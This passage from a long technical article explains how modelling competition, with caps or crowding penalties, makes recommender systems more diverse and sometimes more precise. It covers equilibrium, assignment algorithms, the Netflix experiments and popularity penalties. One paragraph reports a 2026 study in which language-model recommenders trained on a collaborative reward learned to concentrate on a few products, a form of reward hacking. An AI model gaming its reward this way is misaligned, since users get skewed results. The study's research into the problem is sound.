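In other words, occupancy is proportional to *u*^(1/*b*). For the ten diners, this formula predicts occupancies of 4.8, 3.3 and 1.9 when *b* is 1, and 6.1, 3.0 and 1.0 when *b* is 0.5, so the formula works well even for a small group.

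Animals that share food can follow the same rule. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) describes an experiment in which the biologist Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks from both ends of a tank. On average, the fish split between the two ends in proportion to the food supplied at each. This is the *b* = 1 case, in which the fish at each end share a fixed amount of food.

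Under this rule, the result is also sensitive to *b*. An item with twice the score of another gets twice as many users if *b* is 1, four times as many if *b* is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many if *b* is 0.1. The same *b* can therefore have very different effects on different scoring methods. Predicted ratings of 4.4 and 4.0 stars differ by only 10%, so with *b* = 0.1 the higher-rated film gets 2.6 times as many users. ProbS gave Dora scores of 0.25 for the hit and 0.125 for the cult film. If all users had those scores, the hit would get about a thousand times as many users as the cult film with the same *b*. A cap avoids this problem when users choose in turn, because their choices then depend only on the order of the scores.

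### Three ways to assign items

In the simplest procedure, users arrive in random order and each takes the item that currently has the highest value for them. For lists of several items, Yu and colleagues repeat the cycle until every list is full. The procedure is fast and resembles a live website, where people arrive one after another. But the result depends on the order, so Gualdi and colleagues average over 1,000 random orders.

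Early users may regret their choice. Somebody who chose an empty bar may want to leave once fifty others have come in. A different procedure therefore lets users switch until nobody wants to move, a state called a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who moves adds to the crowd at the new item, so a user at item A stays if, for every other item B,

*u* of A ÷ (*n* of A)^*b* ≥ *u* of B ÷ (*n* of B + 1)^*b*

Gualdi and colleagues contrast the bar with a theatre. A theatregoer with a good seat has no reason to care how many people book afterwards, so arrival order is the better model for theatres.

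With this competition term and positive scores, switching always stops, even though each move makes an item more crowded and may drive somebody else away. The proof uses the product of all users' scores for their current items, divided by (1 × 2 × … × *n*)^*b* for each item. When a user moves to a better item, this quantity rises by the same factor as that user's own value. It can never return to an earlier level, and there are only finitely many assignments, so the moves must end. *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) cites a general theorem that covers this case.

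The argument relies on crowding reducing everyone's value by the same factor. If some users mind crowds more than others, they can keep switching forever, and Milchtaich gives an example with three users and three items that returns to its starting point after six moves. He also proves that an equilibrium still exists, and that some sequence of at most *r* × *N*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2 moves reaches one from any starting point, where *N* is the number of users and *r* the number of items. For ten diners and three restaurants, the limit is 165 moves. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) cites a result that the number of moves needed is also manageable for large groups when all users have the same tastes.

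If each item has a cap on its number of users and users choose in turn, letting them switch afterwards changes nothing. Any item a user would have preferred was already full when they chose, and it stays full.

The remaining procedure looks for the assignment with the highest total value for all users. It may give some users a worse item than they could have had, if others gain more. Gualdi and colleagues use it only with caps. They judged the search too demanding for the soft version, where an item's value to one user depends on how many others have it.

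### When self-interest also gives the best total

When tastes are shared, crowds are large and *b* is between 0 and 1, the Nash equilibrium coincides with the assignment that has the highest total. One would expect the equilibrium total to be lower, because a diner who chooses a busy restaurant makes dinner slightly worse for everyone already there and has no reason to take this into account.

An item with *n* users contributes *n* × *u* ÷ *n*^*b*, or *u* × *n*^(1−*b*), to the total. Adding a user raises this by about (1 − *b*) × *u* ÷ *n*^*b*, because the new user gets *u* ÷ *n*^*b* and the others together lose a fraction *b* of that. This fraction is the same for every item, so the item that is best for the new user is also the one where they add most to the total. Each item's contribution also grows more slowly as it gains users, so once no single user's move can raise the total, moving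 several users at once cannot raise it either.

Milchtaich describes a more general tool that gives the same result, a quantity that rises by exactly what each moving user gains. For shared tastes it is the sum, over all items, of

*u* ÷ 1^*b* + *u* ÷ 2^*b* + … + *u* ÷ *n*^*b*

For large *n*, this is approximately *u* × *n*^(1−*b*) ÷ (1 − *b*), which is the item's contribution to the total divided by a constant, so raising one raises the other.

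The approximation can fail for small groups. If only two of the diners turn up and *b* is 0.5, both go to A, where each gets 7.07, because either would get only 7 at B. Their total is 14.1, but it would be 17 if one went to B. With all ten diners, this gap disappears, and the 6/3/1 split has the highest total of any.

At *b* = 1, a newcomer's gain equals the others' loss. The total for the ten diners is then 21 for every split that leaves no restaurant empty, so maximising it doesn't determine which of these splits to choose. When *b* is greater than 1, each newcomer to an occupied restaurant lowers the total. With *b* = 2, the highest total comes from sending one diner to A, one to B and the other eight to C, where they each get almost nothing. This would be a poor recommendation. Diners choosing for themselves would split 4/3/3.

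When users have different tastes, the equilibrium also differs from the best total, even in large crowds. This is because the loss a newcomer causes depends on how much the other users like the item, but the newcomer chooses based only on their own score.

Suppose a town has a curry house and a pizzeria, and *b* is 0.5. A hundred curry lovers score the curry house at 10 and the pizzeria at 1. Another hundred people score the curry house at 6 and the pizzeria at 5. If the first group eats curry and the second eats pizza, the total value is 150. But each person in the second group can do slightly better by switching to curry, and 18 do so before the advantage disappears. The total falls to about 147 because those who switch make the curry house more crowded for the people who love it. The loss is small here, but it shows why a system that assigns items centrally can sometimes do better than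 users choosing for themselves.

### Finding the best assignment under a cap

With a cap of 1, finding the best total is the assignment problem, a standard problem in mathematics that also arises when a manager matches workers to tasks. Consider three diners and three restaurants with one free table each:

| Diner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Karl | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Lena | 8 | 6 | 1 |

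If they choose in the order listed, Jana takes A, Karl takes B and Lena is left with C, for a total of 16. The total ranges from 15 to 21 across all six orders and averages 18.

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without trying them all. One way to understand it is to imagine that each restaurant has a price, although nobody pays it. All prices start at zero, and each diner wants the restaurant with the highest score minus price. When too many diners want the same restaurants, the algorithm raises the prices of those restaurants together until one of the diners finds another restaurant equally good. If that restaurant is free, the diner takes it, which may free a table for somebody else. If it is taken, the algorithm starts raising its price along with the others.

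All three diners start by wanting A. When its price reaches 1, Jana finds B just as good and takes it. Karl and Lena both still want A until its price reaches 2, when Lena becomes equally happy with B. Three diners are now competing for two restaurants, so both prices rise by 3, to 5 for A and 3 for B. At those prices, Karl finds C, which is still free, as good as A. He takes C, Lena gets A and Jana keeps B. The total score is 4 + 8 + 9, or 21.

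At the final prices, each diner has the restaurant with their highest score minus price, so no other assignment can increase the sum of scores minus prices. The three prices add up to 8 however the diners are seated, so no other assignment can increase the total score either.

*Computing a many-to-many matching with demands and capacities between two sets* (2022) gives the running time of the basic algorithm as proportional to the cube of the number of users when there are as many items, so doubling both makes it take about eight times as long. One can handle a cap of *m* above 1 by treating each item as *m* separate copies, but this also uses more memory. Gualdi and colleagues had 2,000 users and 2,000 items, so a cap of 12 produced 24,000 copies. They ran out of memory at higher caps.

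Much of this computing time comes from copying items. In *Solving a Special Type of Optimal Transport Problem*, Xie, Luo and Huo (2022) modified the algorithm so that one item can take several users directly. When the caps add up to the number of users, the running time is proportional to users³ with copying and users² × items with their version. With 10,000 users and 100 items, their version does roughly a hundred times less work. They note that a different method from 1992 already had the same order of running time, so faster exact methods existed before anyone applied caps to recommendations.

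Yu and colleagues instead use simulated annealing, an approximate method. They try to minimise the sum of ranks, where a user who gets their first choice adds 1 and a user who gets their fifth choice adds 5. This differs slightly from maximising scores, because moving a user down one place adds 1 to the sum whether the two items have nearly equal scores or very different ones.

The method starts from the assignment that users reach by choosing in random order. It then picks two users at random and works out how the sum of ranks would change if they swapped items. It makes every swap that reduces the sum. A swap that increases the sum by Δ goes ahead with probability

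exp(−Δ ÷ *T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Yu and colleagues start *T* at 10,000 and multiply it by 0.95 after each round of 100 attempted swaps per user. A swap that makes the sum worse by ten places has a 99.9% chance of going ahead at the start, 37% when *T* has fallen to 10, and less than 0.01% when it reaches 1. The search ends when a whole round passes without a change, or after 1,000 rounds. For 2,000 users, this means up to 200 million attempted swaps.

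Accepting bad swaps early on helps the search escape assignments that a series of swaps could improve but no single swap can. Yu and colleagues also test a quicker method that can get stuck in such assignments because it accepts only improvements.

Swapping changes which users get an item but not how many do, so the effective number of items stays the same as after the random-order assignment. Any benefit comes from a better match between users and items. Yu and colleagues also tried moving single users to other items, which can change the number of users per item, but found no significant improvement.

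### How occupancy spreads when tastes differ

Real users agree on some things and disagree on others. To study how this affects crowding, Gualdi and colleagues generate artificial scores with a known amount of agreement:

*u* = √*c* × *q* + √(1 − *c*) × *x*

*q* is the item's quality, which is the same for all users, and *x* is one user's individual taste for that item. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The setting *c* is the correlation between two users' scores, which are unrelated when *c* is 0 and identical when it is 1. The square roots keep the spread of scores the same for any *c*.

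About half of these scores are negative, and dividing a negative score by *n*^*b* leaves it negative. A user therefore never takes an item they score below zero if they score another above zero, however crowded that other item is. When *c* is 1, about half the items get no users, and the rest follow the earlier rule, with occupancy proportional to *q*^(1/*b*).

When *c* is less than 1, even an item of middling quality attracts some users who happen to like it. Gualdi and colleagues represent this by adding a constant, *F*, to the item's shared quality:

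√*c* × *q* + *F* = *A* × *ν*^*b*

where *ν* is the item's occupancy divided by the average occupancy, and *A* makes the occupancies add up to the number of users. Since the distribution of *q* is known, this gives a formula for how occupancy varies between items:

*f*(*ν*) = *b* × *A* × *ν*^(*b*−1) ÷ √(2π*c*) × exp(−(*A* × *ν*^*b* − *F*)² ÷ 2*c*)

The published formula has 1 − *c* in place of *c*, but the two are equal at *c* = 0.5, the only case that Gualdi and colleagues plot.

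They compared the formula with a simulation in which 500,000 users in turn each chose one of 1,000 items. It matched the simulated distribution well for *b* = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. However, they had to set *F* by hand for each value of *b* (2.5, 3.0 and 4.5 respectively), because their theoretical estimates were too crude to fit. The formula therefore cannot predict the occupancies for a new value of *b* until somebody has found the right *F*.

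With those fitted values, weaker competition (a smaller *b*) concentrates users on fewer items. When *b* is 0.5, an item one standard deviation above average in quality gets about 760 users, and an item one standard deviation below gets about 240. When *b* is 0.1, they get about 850 and 36. The effective number of items, out of 1,000, is roughly 780 for *b* = 0.5, 550 for *b* = 0.25, and a little over 200 for *b* = 0.1. Even weak competition keeps a few hundred items in use, partly because these users agree only moderately about which items are best.

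## The DVD rental experiment, and why precision rose with diversity

Gualdi and colleagues tested their method on DVD rental data from Netflix, where they did not expect crowding to do much harm. A moderate cap on the number of users per film made the recommendations both more precise and more diverse, even though a cap should lower precision by giving some people a film that the system scored lower for them. The claim that modelling competition can improve both measures goes back to this 2013 result. They argue that the cap corrects a mistake that the scoring method makes for many users at once, an explanation that does not involve competition for DVDs.

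### Fourteen users per film

The data came from the Netflix Prize contest. Gualdi and colleagues picked 2,000 users at random from those who had rated at least 100 films, and 2,000 films from those with at least 10,000 ratings. These users had given these films 592,995 ratings. The researchers hid 10% of the data and used the rest to score the films with two methods. SVD, a vector model named after singular value decomposition, predicts star ratings. ProbS, the random-walk method, ignores the star values. For ProbS, they kept only the 515,342 ratings of three stars or more and treated each as a choice.

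Each user then received a single film. In the simplest version, users chose in random order.

With SVD scores, precision was highest at a cap of 14 users per film. This cap raised the effective number of films from 11 to about 155. Dividing the 2,000 users by these numbers shows that the average user received the same film as about 180 others without a cap, and about 12 others with it.

Most of this increase in diversity is simple arithmetic. If no film has more than *m* users, the sum of the squared counts is at most *m* times the number of users, so

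effective number of items ≥ number of users ÷ *m*

For 2,000 users and a cap of 14, the effective number must be at least 143, even if the scores are random. Surprisingly, precision also rose.

Precision peaked at an intermediate cap and fell when caps were very tight. The soft version, which divides each score by *n*^*b*, also improved precision at intermediate strengths. The improvement was larger when users could switch films until nobody wanted to switch again.

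Gualdi and colleagues ruled out the explanation that moving people down their lists helps because SVD ranks films badly near the top. They gave everyone their second-ranked film, then everyone their third, and so on, with no cap. Precision fell with each step down the lists.

### Larger gains from better assignment

Yu and colleagues extended the test in 2015, again with 2,000 users, 2,000 films and one recommendation per user. They compared four ways of assigning films under a cap. The table shows the best precision each achieved, relative to no cap, and the effective number of films at that precision. Without a cap, the effective number was 4.7.

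| Assignment method | Gain in precision | Effective number of films |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose in random order | 5% | about 18 (3.9 times higher) |
| Swaps between users, improvements only | 21% | about 66 (14 times higher) |
| Simulated annealing | 24% | about 66 (14 times higher) |
| Hungarian algorithm | 27% | over 235 (more than 50 times higher) |

Better assignment therefore increased both measures. When users choose in random order, those who come late may find all their favourites full and have to go far down their lists. The other methods look for swaps that keep users closer to the top of their lists, so the cap can be tighter before the poor matches outweigh the benefit. By the arithmetic above, for an effective number of about 18, the best cap for users choosing in random order must have been at least 109, while for the two swapping methods it could have been as low as 31.

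At any given cap, the first three methods are equally diverse and differ only in who gets which film, so the cap alone does not determine precision.

Yu and colleagues do not name the scoring method behind these lists. It was probably not the SVD model from 2013, since the uncapped recommendations were more than twice as concentrated as that model's. The percentages in the table therefore may not apply to the 2013 result with a cap of 14. Gualdi and colleagues plotted a curve for that result but gave no percentage.

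### How a constraint can raise precision

Moving a user to a lower-ranked film changes precision only if one of the two films is a hit and the other is a miss. For precision to rise, the cap must replace misses with hits more often than it replaces hits with misses.

This can happen even if top-ranked films are better on average, because the cap moves an atypical group of users, those whose top film is also at the top of many other lists.

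Suppose a system recommends one film to each of 100 users. Fifty get the same film, but only 10% of them chose it in the held-out data, which counts as a hit. The other 50 each get a different film, and 40% of those are hits, so the total is 5 + 20 = 25 hits. Suppose also that everyone's second-ranked film has a 20% chance of being a hit. If each film can go to at most ten users, 40 users move from the crowded film to their second choice. The expected number of hits is then 1 from the ten who keep the crowded film, 8 from the 40 who move and 20 from everyone else, or 29 in all. Precision rises from 25% to 29%, even though second-ranked films are less precise overall than top-ranked ones.

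If 30% of the 50 users had chosen the crowded film, the system would have been right to recommend it so widely, and the same cap would have reduced hits from 35 to 31.

The explanation that Gualdi and colleagues give can be set out as an argument:

1. The scoring method makes errors.
2. The errors put the same films at the top of many users' lists.
3. The users' real choices do not favour those films to the same extent.
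4. A cap on those films therefore removes more misses than hits.

The film data strongly support the first two steps. Precision was around 0.25 for ProbS and lower for SVD without a cap, so at least about three-quarters of SVD's recommendations were misses. Because the effective number of films was only 11, most of those misses must have involved a small number of films. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step, which might fail if a crowded film is still the best available choice for most of the people who receive it, as in the version of the example where the cap did harm.

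### Artificial lists with a known bias

To test this explanation, Gualdi and colleagues built artificial recommendation lists in which they controlled the errors. They again used 2,000 users and 2,000 films, and gave each user about ten hidden choices, drawn at random from all the films. The top place on a list had a 25% chance of going to one of these choices, and the chance decreased further down the list. Otherwise, the place went to a film the user had not chosen, and films with a higher "hidden variable" were more likely to fill it. This variable stands for any property that a scoring method might wrongly favour, such as popularity. Its values came from a log-normal distribution, so most were modest and a few were very large.

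These rules concentrate the errors on a few films while spreading the hits evenly. On average, each film is a hit at the top of 0.25 lists. A film with the median value of the hidden variable is also a miss at the top of about 0.45 lists on average, so more than a third of its top places are hits. A film with 30 times that value, which is near the maximum for 2,000 films, averages about 14 misses and the same 0.25 hits. Fewer than 2% of its top places are hits, so capping it does almost no harm.

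Precision in these lists was highest at an intermediate cap. This held for all three formulas Gualdi and colleagues tried for how quickly the chance of a hit falls with rank.

They then changed the rules to see when the gain would disappear. When errors fell on all films equally, any cap that moved users lowered precision, because crowded films were no worse than others and moving down the list only reduced the chance of a hit. The gain also disappeared when the hidden variable influenced users' choices in the same way as the errors. If the system recommended one film 30 times as often as another, users also chose it 30 times as often. A cap could still help when choices and errors followed different biases.

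Between these cases, some of the hidden choices follow the system's bias and the rest are random. A cap can then raise precision only if the random share exceeds a threshold. Gualdi and colleagues left open how to calculate this threshold in general.

The artificial lists show that the mechanism works, but they are far less concentrated than the real ones. Without a cap, their rules imply an effective number of about 670 films, compared with 11 for SVD on the Netflix data. So they are weak evidence about how much of the gain on real data comes from the mechanism.

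### Which error did the cap correct?

Popularity bias may explain why precision rose with diversity for ProbS, whose top-ranked films were much more popular than those further down. If anything, SVD slightly favoured less popular films, so popularity bias does not explain why a cap of 14 was best for it.

Gualdi and colleagues therefore say only that the cap corrects biases "whatever they are", and suggest that the size of the improvement could be used to measure bias. This makes the explanation hard to refute. If the gain in precision is the only evidence of bias, then using bias to explain the gain is circular. A stronger test would identify the films that SVD recommended too widely and check whether the users who received those recommendations chose the films unusually rarely.

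Average ratings are one possible explanation. A model that predicts star ratings will tend to give high scores to films that most of their viewers loved, even for people who would never rent them. A few such films could then appear at the top of many lists without being the most popular. This would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it.

Some of the gain in precision might instead come from the test, because tests on held-out data favour methods that recommend popular films. SVD leaned slightly towards less popular films, which Gualdi and colleagues give as a reason for its low precision. Moving users down their SVD lists may have led them to slightly more popular films, which were more likely to be in the held-out data. That would have raised precision whether or not users would have preferred the new films.

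Consistent with this, SVD's precision rose further, to about the same level as ProbS's, when Gualdi and colleagues gave popular films higher caps than obscure ones. The same change made no substantial difference to ProbS, which already favoured popular films.

However, people do go on to choose popular films, so sampling alone doesn't explain the popularity of held-out films. In *Prediction in complex systems*, Vidmer, Zeng and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.77 between the number of users each film in the Netflix data already had and the number it gained over the next 200 days. This suggests that when a method favours popular films, its users also favour them to a considerable extent. In that situation, the artificial lists showed no gain from a cap.

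The same study found the opposite pattern in international trade. Products that many countries already exported gained slightly fewer new exporters than other products, with a correlation of −0.28. ProbS predicted new exports less accurately than a related method that does not favour popular items. If the bias explanation is right, a cap should help ProbS more with exports than with films, but Vidmer and colleagues did not try one.

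### How far the film data can be trusted

Neither paper describes choosing the cap on separate data, so both may overstate the gain. Gualdi and colleagues found the best cap by measuring precision on the same held-out choices they used to report the gain. Yu and colleagues tuned their scoring methods on a second hidden sample, but do not mention doing so for the caps.

At a precision of 0.25, 2,000 recommendations produce about 500 hits. By a rough calculation, a different random sample of users and hidden choices would typically change that number by about 20. A 5% gain is only 25 extra hits, so picking the best-scoring of many caps could by chance account for a good part of it. A 27% gain is 135 extra hits, far too many to explain this way. Comparing both versions on the same users also cancels some of the random variation.

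The choice of users and films limits the result more seriously. In the 2013 sample, the average user had rated almost 300 of the 2,000 films, or about 15%. That is roughly ten times the share in the larger Netflix sample that Yu and colleagues used to compare scoring methods. With so much data per user, a film further down the list may still be a good match, but the system has much less basis for choosing a replacement for somebody with five ratings. The sample also left out obscure films, so the experiment cannot show whether a cap helps people find them.

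The experiment also simplified by recommending only one film per user. Gualdi and colleagues report that the length of the list made little difference in their tests, but they give results only for lists of one film. Real systems usually show several films, and a user who loses their first choice because of a cap may still get the next nine.

Choosing the held-out data at random is also a problem because it lets a system use what somebody watched in December to guess what they had watched in June. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) reports that network-based methods, the family that includes ProbS, perform worse when the held-out choices are the most recent ones. Yu and colleagues had found the same in preliminary tests, even after excluding items that were new in the held-out data. They did not report whether a cap still helps in such tests.

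The 2015 extension is also not an independent replication. Matúš Medo is an author of both papers, and Yu and colleagues report 592,995 links between users and films, exactly the number of ratings in the 2013 sample. They say the users and films were chosen at random and don't mention the minimum activity that Gualdi and colleagues required, but the matching figure strongly suggests that the sample is the same. The extension is good evidence that better assignment increases the gain on these data, but it doesn't show that other data would give the same result.

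### Later tests by other researchers

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on a modern recommender. The closest independent test is in Antikacioglu and Ravi's *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017). They recommended ten films each to 8,000 Netflix users and 5,800 MovieLens users, and set a target for how often the system should recommend each film. When every film had the same target, that target was about 16 recommendations.

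The target works much like a soft cap. The total number of recommendations is fixed, so each recommendation above one film's target leaves another film one short. The method first minimizes the total excess, then picks the assignment with the highest scores among those that achieve that minimum. It can only give users films from their own top 50 or, in more aggressive versions, from up to their top 500. The table shows precision on held-out data.

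| Scoring method | Netflix: original | Top 50 | Top 500 | MovieLens: original | Top 50 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.615 | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.248 |
| Similar users | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.563 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.342 |
| Similar items | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.620 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 0.358 |
| Vector model | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.440 | 0.433 | 0.414 | 0.331 |

The random walk, a close relative of ProbS, had the strongest popularity bias of the four methods. It was also the only one that became more precise on both datasets, as we would expect if the bias explanation is right. The vector model was the most precise to begin with and lost precision on both. Allowing films from the top 500 made recommendations much more diverse but reduced precision for every method.

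The gains in precision were small, and so were some of the increases in diversity. For the random walk on Netflix with films from the top 50, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.990 to 0.988. Diversity rose more on MovieLens with films from the top 250, where the coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.896 while precision stayed almost the same. Antikacioglu and Ravi confirm that spreading recommendations can improve precision or leave it intact, but the gains they found were far smaller than 27%.

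Two later studies tested related corrections on newer systems. In *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack*, Jaspal and Agarwal (2025) worked on the stage of a Meta video recommender that picks 1,000 candidates for each user from a huge catalogue. They explain the problem with two videos, one with 20 positive reactions from 40 showings and the other with 7 from 10. The first has more positive reactions, but people who see the second are more likely to enjoy it. Their model estimates how likely each video is to be shown and lowers its score accordingly. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the strength of the correction.

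Without the correction, the 1,000 candidates included 29.8% of the videos that users reacted to positively. That share rose to 31.7% at a strength of 0.65 and fell to 28.0% at full strength, so here too accuracy peaked at an intermediate setting. In a live test, the system retrieved 25% more distinct videos. Jaspal and Agarwal say that engagement held steady but give no figures for it. The correction resembles a competition term, but it uses an estimate of exposure learned from past data instead of counting how many users are receiving a video now.

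Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, come closest to testing whether an error shared across users causes concentration. They trained small language models to recommend beauty and sports products on Amazon, using scores from an older type of recommender as the reward. The training made the models concentrate their recommendations on fewer products. The researchers then split each score into the product's average across all users and how far the individual user's score differed from that average.

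In one setting with 15,750 users, models rewarded for the average alone put only 32 different products at the top of anybody's list. Models rewarded for only the personal part put 1.5 to 4.1 times as many different products at the top as models rewarded for the full score. Accuracy hardly changed. The share of users whose next choice appeared in their top ten rose slightly in three of the four main settings and fell in the other, from 8.4% to 8.1%. The test used each user's most recent choice, which avoids much of the problem with random held-out data.

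These results support the idea that a part of the score common to all users can cause concentration without adding much accuracy. They also suggest a more direct remedy than a cap, which is to remove the common part of the score before the model learns from it, as Li and colleagues do. A cap restricts any film that reaches the limit, whether or not the film suits the users it is recommended to. However, Li and colleagues' method doesn't count how many users receive a product, so it cannot guarantee that the number stays below a given limit.

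### Where the trade-off begins

The DVD experiment shows that precision and diversity need not conflict if the original recommendations contain a correctable error. As the cap tightened, both rose until precision peaked. Tightening the cap beyond that point increased diversity but lowered precision, although recommendations could still be at least as precise as the uncapped ones if the cap was only somewhat tighter. In a system without shared errors, even a mild cap would reduce precision.

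The improvement is also not evidence that people were competing for DVDs. Precision does not depend on how many users are recommended a film, and the held-out choices would be the same if every disc had been in stock. If a cap had spared customers a wait for a popular title, the results would not have shown it. Measuring that benefit would require data on what happens to people when the system sends too many of them to the same item.

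## Popularity penalties and variety within one list

Two other methods make recommendations more diverse, and both are easy to confuse with modelling competition. A popularity penalty lowers the scores of items that many people chose in the past. Variety within one list means offering each user several kinds of item, because the system cannot be sure what they want today. Both methods affect whether increasing diversity reduces precision, but neither accounts for how many users the system is currently sending to an item.

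### Past popularity and present occupancy

The simplest popularity penalty looks like the competition term, with popularity *k* in place of occupancy *n*:

popularity penalty: value = *u* ÷ *k*^*a*

competition term: value = *u* ÷ *n*^*b*

The popularity penalty and the competition term often have similar effects, because an item that many people chose in the past usually gets many recommendations now. Their effects differ when a little-known item suddenly tops everyone's list. Suppose a town has an old restaurant with 400 past customers and a new one with four, all of whom loved it. The system scores the new restaurant at 9 and the old one at 8 for each of 1,000 diners. With *a* = 0.5, the penalty divides the 9 by 2 and the 8 by 20, giving 4.5 and 0.4. This widens the new restaurant's lead, so the system still sends all 1,000 diners there. With *b* = 0.5, the competition term sends about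 560 diners to the new restaurant and 440 to the old one.

The penalty lowers the new restaurant's value only after the system has recorded the visits. If everyone follows the recommendation, the new restaurant has 1,004 past customers the next day and its value drops to 0.28, so the system sends all 1,000 diners to the old one. That lowers the old restaurant's value to 0.21, and on the third day everyone goes back to the new one. Both restaurants get customers over the week, but one of them is overcrowded every evening. To imitate a competition term, the system would have to update *k* after every recommendation and quickly discard old choices.

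The opposite case is a restaurant that was busy for years but is empty tonight. A popularity penalty still lowers its score, while a competition term barely changes it.

In Gualdi and colleagues' tests on DVD rentals, the SVD model concentrated recommendations on a few films without favouring popular ones. A popularity penalty would therefore have had no popularity bias to correct, but a cap on occupancy still helped.

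### Mixing ProbS with heat spreading

The best-studied popularity penalty modifies ProbS, the random-walk method that favoured the hit over the cult film. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, combined it with heat spreading, which averages values where ProbS splits and sums them. Each item the user has chosen starts at a temperature of 1, and all others start at 0. Every user then takes the average temperature of their items, and every item then takes the average temperature of its users.

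In the earlier example, Dora has seen only the western, so her temperature is 1. Emil, Finn and Gina have each seen the western and one other film, so they are at 0.5. Hugo and Iris have seen only the hit, so they are at 0. The hit scores 0.25, the average of its four viewers. The cult film's only viewer is Gina, so it scores 0.5, and heat spreading recommends it to Dora.

Averaging removes the advantage of a large audience but can favour items with very few users, because an item with a single user needs only one good match to reach the top. On data from Delicious, a site for sharing web links, the average item in a list of 20 had 346 users with ProbS and 2.2 with heat spreading. On Netflix data, heat spreading was less precise than recommending films at random, while ProbS was about 70 times more precise than random.

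The mixture has a setting, *λ*, that moves between the two methods. The share of a unit on item B that ends up on item A becomes

*W*(B to A) = (sum of 1 ÷ *number of items chosen*, over users who chose both) ÷ ((*k* of A)^(1−*λ*) × (*k* of B)^*λ*)

The mixture is ProbS when *λ* = 1 and heat spreading when *λ* = 0. For Dora, the hit scores 0.25 whatever *λ* is, because the hit and the western have four viewers each. The cult film scores 0.5 ÷ 4^*λ*, so it ranks above the hit if *λ* is below 0.5. The popularity of A is the same whichever item the resource came from, so the mixture divides each item's total by *k*^(1−*λ*), which is the simple penalty above with *a* = 1 − *λ*.

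One might expect intermediate settings to give intermediate results, with some precision lost for each gain in diversity. But Zhou and colleagues found settings that improved both. They chose *λ* to rank the hidden choices as high as possible on average, and compared the results with those of ProbS:

| Data | *λ* | Change in precision | Change in difference between users' lists |
|---|---|---|---|
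| Netflix | 0.23 | +16.5% | +28.5% |
| RateYourMusic | 0.41 | +10.8% | +20.1% |
| Delicious | 0.66 | −6.0% | +22.5% |

Even on Delicious, other values of *λ* improved precision and diversity together.

These figures may flatter the mixture, since Zhou and colleagues picked *λ* using the same hidden choices that they used for the comparison. Yu and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by choosing *λ* on a separate hidden sample. The mixture still improved on ProbS on both sets of film data, with lists of 50:

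| Method | MovieLens: precision | MovieLens: difference | Netflix: precision | Netflix: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbS | 0.073 | 0.617 | 0.055 | 0.425 |
| Heat spreading | 0.023 | 0.856 | 0.001 | 0.798 |
| Mixture | 0.085 | 0.808 | 0.061 | 0.567 |

On MovieLens, the greater difference between lists corresponds to a rise in the effective number of films from about 130 to about 260. The films within each list also became less similar. Of the 17 methods compared besides ProbS and pure heat spreading, 15 beat ProbS on both precision and diversity on MovieLens. Both can therefore rise together without a competition term.

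The likely reason is that the original scores contained an error shared by many users, which is also the reason Gualdi and colleagues gave for the cap. The error is easier to identify here and seems to be a bias towards popular films. The films that ProbS recommended on MovieLens had 231 users on average, and the mixture reduced this to 172. Random held-out data favour popular items, so a method that recommends less popular films and still gets more hits has probably matched films to users better.

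The gain did not extend to Yu and colleagues' Amazon data, where the average user had chosen fewer than six items. Precision stayed at 0.004 and the difference between lists fell slightly, from 0.990 to 0.964. The ProbS lists already had almost nothing in common, so there was little concentration to correct.

A penalty's measured performance also depends on which choices the researchers hide for testing. When Zhou and colleagues hid only choices of Netflix films with fewer than 100 users, heat spreading was much more precise than ProbS, though both did worse than random recommendations.

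### Weakening the ranking that all users share

In vector models, popularity enters mainly through the first layer of the score table, the ranking that all users share. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise the strength of that layer during training. The model minimises

training error + *β* × *σ*₁²

where *σ*₁ is the strength of the first layer and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If the training error is a plain sum of squared errors and training runs to completion, the effect is simple. The first layer's strength is divided by 1 + *β*, and the other layers stay as they were, as long as the first remains the strongest. A layer that would have reached a strength of 10 stops at 8 when *β* is 0.25. Popular items lose part of their lead, and individual tastes decide more of the ranking.

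Calculating *σ*₁ exactly at every step is slow. On MovieLens, one pass through the data took 649 seconds with the exact calculation and 0.18 seconds without any penalty. Lin and colleagues instead add up each item's scores over all users and use the totals to approximate the first layer's item values. This brought the time back down to 0.18 seconds, and the estimate of *σ*₁ was within 1% of the true value.

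They then measured accuracy on two tests, using a score that gives more credit for hits near the top of a list. The ordinary test hides a random sample of choices. The balanced test hides a sample in which popular and obscure items appear equally often. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with the same model without the penalty.

| Data | Ordinary test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | +8% | +17% |
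| Douban (reviews) | +4% | +60% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | +7% | +55% |
| Gowalla (visits to places) | +14% | +61% |
| Globo (news) | −2% | about nine times higher |

Some of the gain on the balanced test comes from the test's design, which favours any method that recommends obscure items more often. On the ordinary test, which is more demanding, the penalty improved accuracy on four of the five datasets. It also beat five other corrections for popularity bias in every comparison except the ordinary test on Globo. News may be an exception because many readers want the same story on the same day, but Lin and colleagues do not examine this.

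The results are less informative about aggregate diversity. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the recommended items came from outside the most popular group, and a system could score perfectly by recommending the same 20 obscure items to everyone. The penalty would weaken a new item that scored highly for all users, because that item would be part of the shared ranking, but it would not limit how many users received the item. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat popularity as fixed, although it changes over time and in response to recommendations.

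### Why a tenth romance adds so little

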